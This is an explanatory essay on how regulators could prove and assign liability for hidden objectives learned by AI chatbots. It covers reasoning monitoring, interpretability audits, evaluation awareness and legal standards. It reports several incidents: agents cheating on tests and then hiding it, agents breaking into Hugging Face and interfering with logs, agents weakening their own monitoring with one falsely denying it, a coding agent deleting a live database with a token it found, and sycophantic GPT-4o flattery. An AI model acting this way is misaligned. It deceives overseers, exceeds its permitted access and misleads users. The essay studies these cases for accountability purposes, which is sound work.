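Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown by about a quarter. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept discussing shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in discussion.

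Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed to the figures and added that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. An investigator can infer less from innocent-looking reasoning when a model is better at this.

Written reasoning is still worth demanding, because nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in it even at the end of Google's run. An explicit statement of an improper aim is useful evidence, particularly if it recurs across many conversations and the answers change with it. The absence of such statements proves little unless the developer can show that it never scored the reasoning. Whether it did is an ordinary question of fact that should be answerable from training records.

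### Activations inside the model

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns a question into an answer. People can't read them directly, so researchers use tools to interpret them. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, is a second, simpler network that breaks the activations down into "features", each of which tends to become active when the text concerns a particular subject. Researchers record the activations on a set of questions, extract the features, label them and look for any they wouldn't expect from those questions.

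This helped with an AuditBench model that was sceptical of AI regulation. In ordinary chat, the agent found the scepticism in one of 16 attempts. With the autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about specific laws. It succeeded in 14 with another tool, which has a model describe activations in words, but in 15 with each of two black-box methods.

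Features tend to identify a subject but not the model's goal. One model cheated on programming problems by storing the test answers. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the cheating. In court, the company's expert could say that any model asked about programming would show the same feature.

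An experiment on the activations would be more persuasive than a label. Suppose researchers find a feature that seems to track how pleased the customer is. When they suppress it, recommendations of Plan A to customers who like the plan fall from 70% to 30%. When they suppress 50 other features, chosen at random, the rate hardly changes. That would be strong evidence that the feature contributes to those recommendations. It still wouldn't prove that the model's goal is to please customers, since a model that simply tends to agree with them might rely on the same feature. Changing a model's internals can also create new behaviour, as the false confessions show.

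### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes that it is being tested. Test questions are often tidier or more dramatic than real ones, and models have been trained on text that includes descriptions of AI tests. Apollo Research has published examples of written reasoning in which a model considers whether hidden tests will check its work. If this recognition changes the model's behavior, the test no longer measures how the model behaves with customers.

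If a model can tell that it is being tested, good behaviour in the test is less reassuring, because the model might behave worse in ordinary use. Bad behaviour loses less of its value as evidence, although the company can argue that the model treated an obviously artificial scenario as a game. Both problems are smaller if the regulator obtains logs of real conversations and checks whether the test results match them.

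Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This may well reflect better training, but a model that had become better at recognizing tests could show the same improvement.

### How far developers are from ruling it out

A developer has the weights, the training data, the logs and the engineers, so it could rule out hidden objectives in its own models if this were easy to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) attempts something close to this in a long chain of claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes,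 an examination of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment, which looks directly for bad behaviour. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise when they are being evaluated more often than the company believes.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, had already questioned such assessments. In a review of Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. Anthropic's assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested there might be more. METR agreed about the risk partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

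In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) found the newer report no more convincing. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* again accepted, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

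Their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR's review was concerned with catastrophes, and its main reassurance doesn't carry over to consumer protection, because a model needs no remarkable abilities to recommend an overpriced broadband plan. A company that advertised its chatbot as free of hidden objectives would be claiming more than METR thinks current methods can support. In the United States, a regulator could challenge that claim for lack of a reasonable basis, even without finding a hidden objective.

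### The civil standard of proof

A regulator in a civil case generally has to show that its allegation is more likely true than not. This standard, called the preponderance of the evidence in the US and the balance of probabilities in Australia and Britain, is far lower than the certainty METR was looking for. Under Australia's Evidence Act, judges must also consider how serious the allegation is, so a court will want firmer evidence before it imposes a large penalty.

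Whether an audit meets this standard depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 chatbots have a hidden commercial bias, and the audit detects 58 of them.

| | False alarms in 10% of clean models | False alarms in 2% of clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 58 | 58 |
| False alarms | 90 | 18 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 39% | 76% |

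At the higher false-alarm rate, an alarm is more likely to be wrong than right, so it could not prove the case alone. But a regulator will usually have more than the audit. If customers have complained and paired tests show skewed answers, the chatbot is no longer a random pick from the 1,000, and the same alarm is much more likely to be right.

### Rules on expert testimony

The expert's testimony must also be admissible. In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges have considered whether a method can be tested, has been peer reviewed, and is accepted in its field, along with its known or potential error rate and the standards that govern its use.

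Repeated prompting should pass without much trouble, because it is a controlled experiment with ordinary statistics that the other side can repeat. Testimony about activations is easier to challenge. Researchers publish these methods and test them on planted behaviours, which helps, but the error rate on commercial models is unknown, and there are few settled standards for how to label a feature or how many to examine. Both sides could cite AuditBench, one to show that scientists have tested the tools and the other to show how often they fail.

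A judge can admit part of this evidence and exclude the rest. An expert might be allowed to testify that suppressing a feature reduced recommendations of Plan A by 40 points, but not that the model "wants" to please customers. The Australian rule has a similar effect. It requires an expert's opinion to be based wholly or substantially on specialised knowledge, and the expert must explain how that knowledge led to the opinion. The judge in Trivago excluded parts of a behavioural economist's report because they lacked such an explanation. An expert who can say only that a software tool labelled a feature "customer approval" would face the same objection.

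### Proving that outputs mislead without proving a goal

An allegation about a trained model can be more or less ambitious, and each step up requires harder evidence:

| What the regulator alleges | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's statements were false | Answers compared with prices or other facts |
| Its advice depended on something that customers would not expect | Paired requests that differ in one detail |
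| Training caused that dependence | Training records and, ideally, a retrained version |
| The model pursues a hidden goal | Tests in new situations, supported by reasoning and activations |

The regulator should usually prove only as much as the company's promise requires. A promise of "the cheapest plan for your needs" calls for the first kind of evidence, while "advice based only on your needs" calls for the second, because a customer's passing remark about Plan A is not a need. Training records can disprove even a promise about how the company trained the model. Only an unusual promise, such as "our assistant has no goals of its own", would require the regulator to prove that the model has a goal.

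Stopping early also avoids an argument that the regulator might lose. Trivago's experts gave two defensible measures of how much price and payments mattered in a formula with only a handful of inputs. With a model that has billions of weights, experts could disagree about whether "pleasing customers" is one objective, several tendencies or just a convenient description, even if they agreed that it told 350 of 500 test customers to buy Plan A.

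The model's goal still matters when a court decides what the company must do next. A company found liable for its chatbot's answers may retrain the chatbot on the same questions the regulator used. If the model had only a habit of praising Plan A, retraining may fix the problem. If it had learned to pursue high ratings, the bias could return in answers about a different plan or about phone contracts. A court that can't tell which is true could order the company to pass new tests, written by someone else, a few months later.

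## Who answers for an objective that nobody chose

Suppose a regulator proves that the broadband site's chatbot learned in training to push Plan A on customers who already liked it. The company replies that it never asked for this and didn't know about it until the regulator called. Even if both claims are true, in most places the company will still be liable for what the chatbot told customers, although its ignorance may greatly reduce what it has to pay.

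### Three wrongs that need different proof

If a company's chatbot falsely tells a customer that Plan A is the cheapest plan for her needs, the only question about responsibility is whether the chatbot's words count as the company's.

The company promises on its home page that "our assistant works only for you". A person wrote that sentence, so the regulator can treat it like any other advertisement.

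In March, an engineer finds the bias and reports it. The company leaves the chatbot and the home page unchanged until June. From March onward, it knows about the bias and doesn't disclose it, which meets the Australian requirement that silence be deliberate.

| Wrong | Does liability depend on what the company knew? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's false statement to a customer | No | Attributing the words to the company |
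| The company's own claim about the chatbot | No | Showing that the claim is specific enough to be false |
| Silence after the company finds the problem | In Australia, yes, if nothing else it said or did was misleading | Proving who knew what, and when |

### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page where the airline said it gave no reduction after the trip. Moffatt applied for the reduction after he flew, but did not get it.

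In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

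The decision does not bind other courts. It also rested on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Under section 5 of the FTC Act or section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law, reasonable care is not a defense to the basic claim. The tribunal did not have to determine why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and its reasoning would also apply to a model that had learned to tell customers what they wanted to hear.

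### Tools and employees

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson reaches a similar result by comparing AI agents to tools. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he said at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, nobody asks what to do about the tool (reported in Zweifel-Keegan's opinion piece, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). According to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), Ferguson added that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions.

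Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody told the system to do what it did than when it followed an instruction. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent had a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the company's live database. This took about nine seconds. The agent broke its written safety rules but stayed within the access that people had given it.

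The comparison with an employee in the CMA's guidance fits a learned objective better. If a salesman lies to meet a target, his employer usually answers for the lie, even if the staff handbook forbids lying. The employer chose the target and put him in front of customers. Similarly, the broadband company chose to reward its chatbot for high ratings and put it in front of customers.

Neither comparison binds a court, but the conclusion hardly needs an analogy under misleading-conduct law, because a company that uses software to answer customers' questions is engaging in trade through that software.

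### When one company's model answers another's customers

The broadband company may have rented its model from a large developer. Under the British guidance, the company remains responsible to its customers, even though it never saw the training data.

The developer may also be liable, but this is less certain. In 2024, over Commissioner Ferguson's dissent, the FTC issued an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, partly because the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that its users would break the law (Holland & Knight, 2026).

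On that reasoning, a developer that doesn't know what its model has learned would rarely answer for what the model tells another company's customers. It would still answer for its own claims. If it sold the model to the broadband company as "unbiased", the FTC could challenge that claim, as it challenged DoNotPay's advertising.

This division is awkward because the broadband company carries most of the liability but can do little to find the bias, while the developer, which has the training records, carries less. A contract can move some of the cost back to the developer if the broadband company is large enough to insist on it.

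### What happens when the law requires intent

Criminal hacking law is far less accommodating. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it.

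Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in reports on the incident, they would read "like a criminal indictment". But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and no human at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not be looking at a charge under the current statute (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

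In the same article, the lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees, arguing that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know this might happen, because ignorance is no longer credible after a second or third. This argument is doubtful in criminal law, since a company can know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that they are breaking into a particular one. It works much better where liability depends on what a company should have known.

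### Where a mental state still matters

Consumer law asks that question mostly when money is at stake. The FTC can order a company to stop deceiving people without proving anything about its state of mind, but several of its other remedies require more:

| What the FTC wants | What it must show about the company's state of mind |
|---|---|
| An order to stop | Nothing |
| Refunds, after it has won a final order in its own proceedings | A reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
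| A civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule | Actual knowledge, or knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" |
| A civil penalty for conduct that it condemned in an earlier case against someone else | Actual knowledge that the conduct was unlawful |
| A civil penalty for breaching an order against the same company | Nothing beyond the breach |

The FTC used to be able to obtain refunds more easily by going straight to a federal court. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), and a bill introduced in the Senate in 2026 would allow it again.

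No FTC rule deals with undisclosed objectives in AI systems. If a company's chatbot misled people because of something the chatbot had learned, the company would therefore probably receive an order but no penalty in its first federal case. State law can be harsher, as it was for Meta in New Mexico, but that state's penalties also depended on wilfulness. Australian courts can impose a penalty for a false representation without proof of knowledge, and can increase it if the conduct was deliberate.

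### Whose mind is it?

A company has no mind of its own, so courts traditionally look for a person whose knowledge counts as the company's. When an AI system learns its objective in training, there may be no such person who knew what the objective was.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a simpler version of the problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange, using software that normally set its prices from other traders' orders. Its programmer had added a fallback price of about ten bitcoin for one ether, for when there were too few orders. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine left almost no orders on the market. Fifteen trades went through at roughly 250 times the going rate, and Quoine reversed them the next day. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 must have known it.

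The majority looked at what the programmer had known, from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. He hadn't set the fallback price to exploit another trader's mistake, so B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of those trades.

The majority's approach depended on the software being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what its programmer had written. The broadband chatbot has no equivalent of the fallback price. Its engineers knew that they were rewarding high ratings, but a court looking for an intention to sell Plan A would find none. Mance's question is more useful for a trained model because it concerns how decent people would have reacted once they saw the results.

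The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant proposes that courts look at systems instead of individuals. Her theory of "systems intentionality" holds that a company shows its intentions through the systems it adopts and keeps. If a billing system overcharges people every month and the company leaves it running, a judge can infer a great deal about the company's intentions without finding a guilty executive.

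The High Court of Australia's decision in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024) gives Bant's theory some support. A private college recruited students through agents, and the students took on government loans to pay its fees. The college used to phone recruits to check that they wanted to enrol, and it withdrew inactive students before they incurred the debt. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards, knowing that this increased the risk of agents signing up people who shouldn't have enrolled. The court unanimously held that this was unconscionable. Justice James Edelman drew on Bant's theory in his own reasons, but the court as a whole didn't adopt it as a general test. The court also didn't have to deal with a case where nobody knew of the risk, because the people running the college had understood it.

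The theory fits the broadband chatbot well from March, when the engineer reported the bias. By keeping the chatbot after that, the company adopted the chatbot's behavior. It is less convincing before March, because the company had adopted star ratings, not a preference for Plan A. A court could still look at the company's system for releasing new models. If the company had scrapped a test for flattery because the test delayed launches, that would closely resemble what the college did.

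### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two posts about what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

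The representation is the weakest part of any case. OpenAI had told users in its release notes that the model would be more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. In February 2025, it wrote in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, that the assistant is there to help users, not to flatter them. That statement is fairly specific, but it describes what OpenAI wanted from its models, and few users would have read it.

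OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, but its posts included no figure for how often this happened. A regulator could measure the frequency by sending the same messages to the old and new versions, as long as OpenAI kept a copy of the one it withdrew.

The cause is unusually well documented. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The model learned to flatter users from a measure the company had chosen, much like the invented chatbot that learned from star ratings.

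It is harder to say whether the flattery mattered to users, because those who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. A satisfaction survey would have favoured OpenAI. It would have been better to ask whether they would have relied on the same advice after learning that the model had been rewarded for pleasing people, but nobody seems to have asked this at the time.

OpenAI's posts also give a timeline of what it knew:

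| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI knew or did, by its own account |
|---|---|
| Before release | Standard tests and a small trial with users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy. |
| 24–25 April | It released the update. |
| 27 April | It concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night. |
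| 28 April | It began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. |
| 29 April and 2 May | It published the two explanations. |

A case about silence would cover only a couple of days, so the period before release is more interesting. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already shown in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people's ratings often favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI had named the problem in its own Model Spec. The company knew of the risk but didn't test for it, and it released the model despite the testers' doubts. This is decent evidence that OpenAI should have known the update was sycophantic, which is enough for some remedies, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did know when it released the update.

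To its credit, OpenAI reversed the decision quickly and published posts explaining the training in more detail than the law required. Without those posts, an outsider could have shown that the model flattered people but could only have guessed why.

### The FTC's investigations

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI organizations over possible breaches of the FTC Act. Officials' accounts of when the investigation began are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson said it opened in the summer, while a senior official said that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago" but also before the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*).

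The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The request for marketing materials suggests a possible approach. The FTC can compare what the companies told customers with their incident records and build a case on the companies' own claims, without having to attribute anything to an agent.

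On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. No public complaint appears to have followed by early December.

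METR's position is less clear. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) lists it among the targets, while Constantin cites a report that the FTC planned to request information from it. Because METR evaluates other organizations' models, it may be more useful as a witness than as a defendant. If developers come to expect regulators to see whatever they show an outside evaluator, some may show less.

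### The White House commitments

The day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, leaders of three AI developers made voluntary safety promises at the White House. Constantin names the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google. The document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", includes a voluntary testing regime, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, dismissed it, saying that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

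Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce the commitments. A broken public promise can deceive customers, but only if it was specific enough to break and mattered to the people who bought the product. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker signed a document in Washington. The FTC would have a much better case against a company that repeated the commitment on its sales pages.

### What is admitted, alleged and unknown

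On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

It is easy to run these events together, but they have quite different standing as evidence:

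| | Admitted by the company | Alleged by others | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | It was sycophantic, and a reward based on user feedback contributed | That OpenAI should have foreseen it is an inference from published research | How often it gave harmful advice |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's agents did it, and the incident was serious | A lawsuit says it broke California's computer-access law, which OpenAI denies | Whether any court will treat the agents' acts as OpenAI's |
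| Weakened monitoring | Two cases, with one false denial | No legal claim, as far as is public | Why the agents did it |
| FTC investigations | The FTC has confirmed them | No public charge | Which statements or practices it may challenge |

A group of state attorneys general has gone further than the FTC. Curi reported that they sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on 14 October, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That claim doesn't require proof that the chatbot learned an objective.

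### People who are not customers

Misleading-conduct law has little to offer a victim like Hugging Face, however clear the agents' behaviour was, because its harm didn't come from believing something OpenAI had told it about a product.

Other legal rules may fill part of the gap. Section 5 also bans unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits, even if nobody holds a false belief. Ohm also pointed to state negligence and product liability law. In September 2026, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the break-in and asked for an order barring the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit", according to Liu.

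Ohm also wants Congress to impose strict liability when an agent causes death, serious injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability the victim doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness, so it wouldn't matter whether anyone chose the objective. But a company that took every sensible precaution would pay as much per incident as one that took none, though it should have fewer incidents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have announced a bill with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack others, LaCasse reports. In December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws, according to Johnson (2026) in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

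### Systems that stay inside the company

The agent that lied about OpenAI's monitoring apparently lied to OpenAI, not to a customer. If a company's customer-service agent had told a customer the same kind of lie, a regulator could have treated it as the company's own false statement.

The law applies again when the company describes its internal controls to outsiders. If a developer tells business customers "we monitor every agent we run", but its agents have switched off some of the monitoring, the statement is false whatever objective the agents were pursuing. A company that says nothing about its controls avoids this risk.

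Safety researchers therefore want access to more than what a company chooses to disclose. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research proposed giving qualified outside researchers the same access as employees throughout a model's development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs to third parties. Both proposals would need new legislation, but they would produce evidence that a consumer regulator could use later.

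### The incentive not to look

A company that studies its own systems may create evidence against itself, as Meta found in New Mexico. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that many incidents never become public.

An invented example shows how the size of the penalty affects this. There is a 20% chance that a company's chatbot has a hidden bias. A test costs $1 million and always finds it, and a repair costs $3 million. If the company doesn't test, the regulator will discover an existing bias one time in four.

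| | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing, repairing and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty for a bias is $10 million either way | $0.5 million | $3.6 million |
| The penalty is $50 million if the company never tested and $1 million if it reported the bias itself | $2.5 million | $1.8 million |

A company that cares only about money will avoid testing its system under the first rule and will test it under the second. The figures exclude customers' lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, which could make testing more or less attractive.

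Existing law slightly favours the second rule. Ignorance is no defence to an order, and several remedies apply to companies that should have known. A company that advertises its chatbot as safe also needs a reasonable basis for that claim, which is hard to establish without testing. But American law provides no fixed penalty reduction for a company that reports itself.

Compulsory reporting is the other obvious answer. In October 2026, a federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs announced that AI companies must immediately notify the government of incidents and fix them, Curi reported. Ferguson has also suggested that the FTC's powers over companies that hide data breaches could reach AI developers. Both ideas fit break-ins better than biased recommendations. Somebody can notice and date a break-in, but a chatbot's recommendations may be biased toward Plan A for a year without anything that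 looks like an incident.

### What an order could require

FTC orders usually last for 20 years, and each breach can cost more than $50,000. The agency doesn't have to prove knowledge to penalize a breach, so a company under an order can be fined when an objective its AI system learned causes a breach, even if nobody at the company knew about the objective.

The wording of an order has to be precise. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order didn't specify what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. An order to "have no hidden objectives" would fail for the same reason.

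A workable order could require an independent auditor to test the broadband chatbot every three months. The auditor would send it 1,000 requests in which the customer says they like Plan A and 1,000 otherwise identical requests that don't mention the plan. The company would breach the order if the chatbot recommended Plan A more than five percentage points more often in the first group. If the chatbot usually recommends Plan A around 40% of the time, an unbiased chatbot would fail by chance about once in 90 tests, so the order should allow a repeat. The auditor should keep the wording of the requests secret and change it each time.

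Keeping logs is cheaper, and Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need records of who authorized each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such records would quickly settle a case like PocketOS. They are less help with a learned preference, because a log can show that the chatbot recommended Plan A without showing why. Companies also have to keep the logs where the agent can't tamper with them. Painter testified that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to interfere with logs.

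The most drastic remedy is to make a company delete a model. The FTC did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about facial recognition and about keeping their photos. Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the models it had built with users' photos. The FTC reasoned that a company shouldn't keep what it made from data it obtained or kept by deception.

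That logic doesn't carry over easily to a model with a learned objective, since the company may have obtained its training data honestly. Deletion would also take the service away from satisfied users. If the bias came from the last stage of training, the company can go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and retrain from there. An order should require the company to place a sealed copy of the model with the auditor before deleting anything. Customers who sue later will need the version that misled them, and so will anyone who wants to check whether its replacement learned the same bias.
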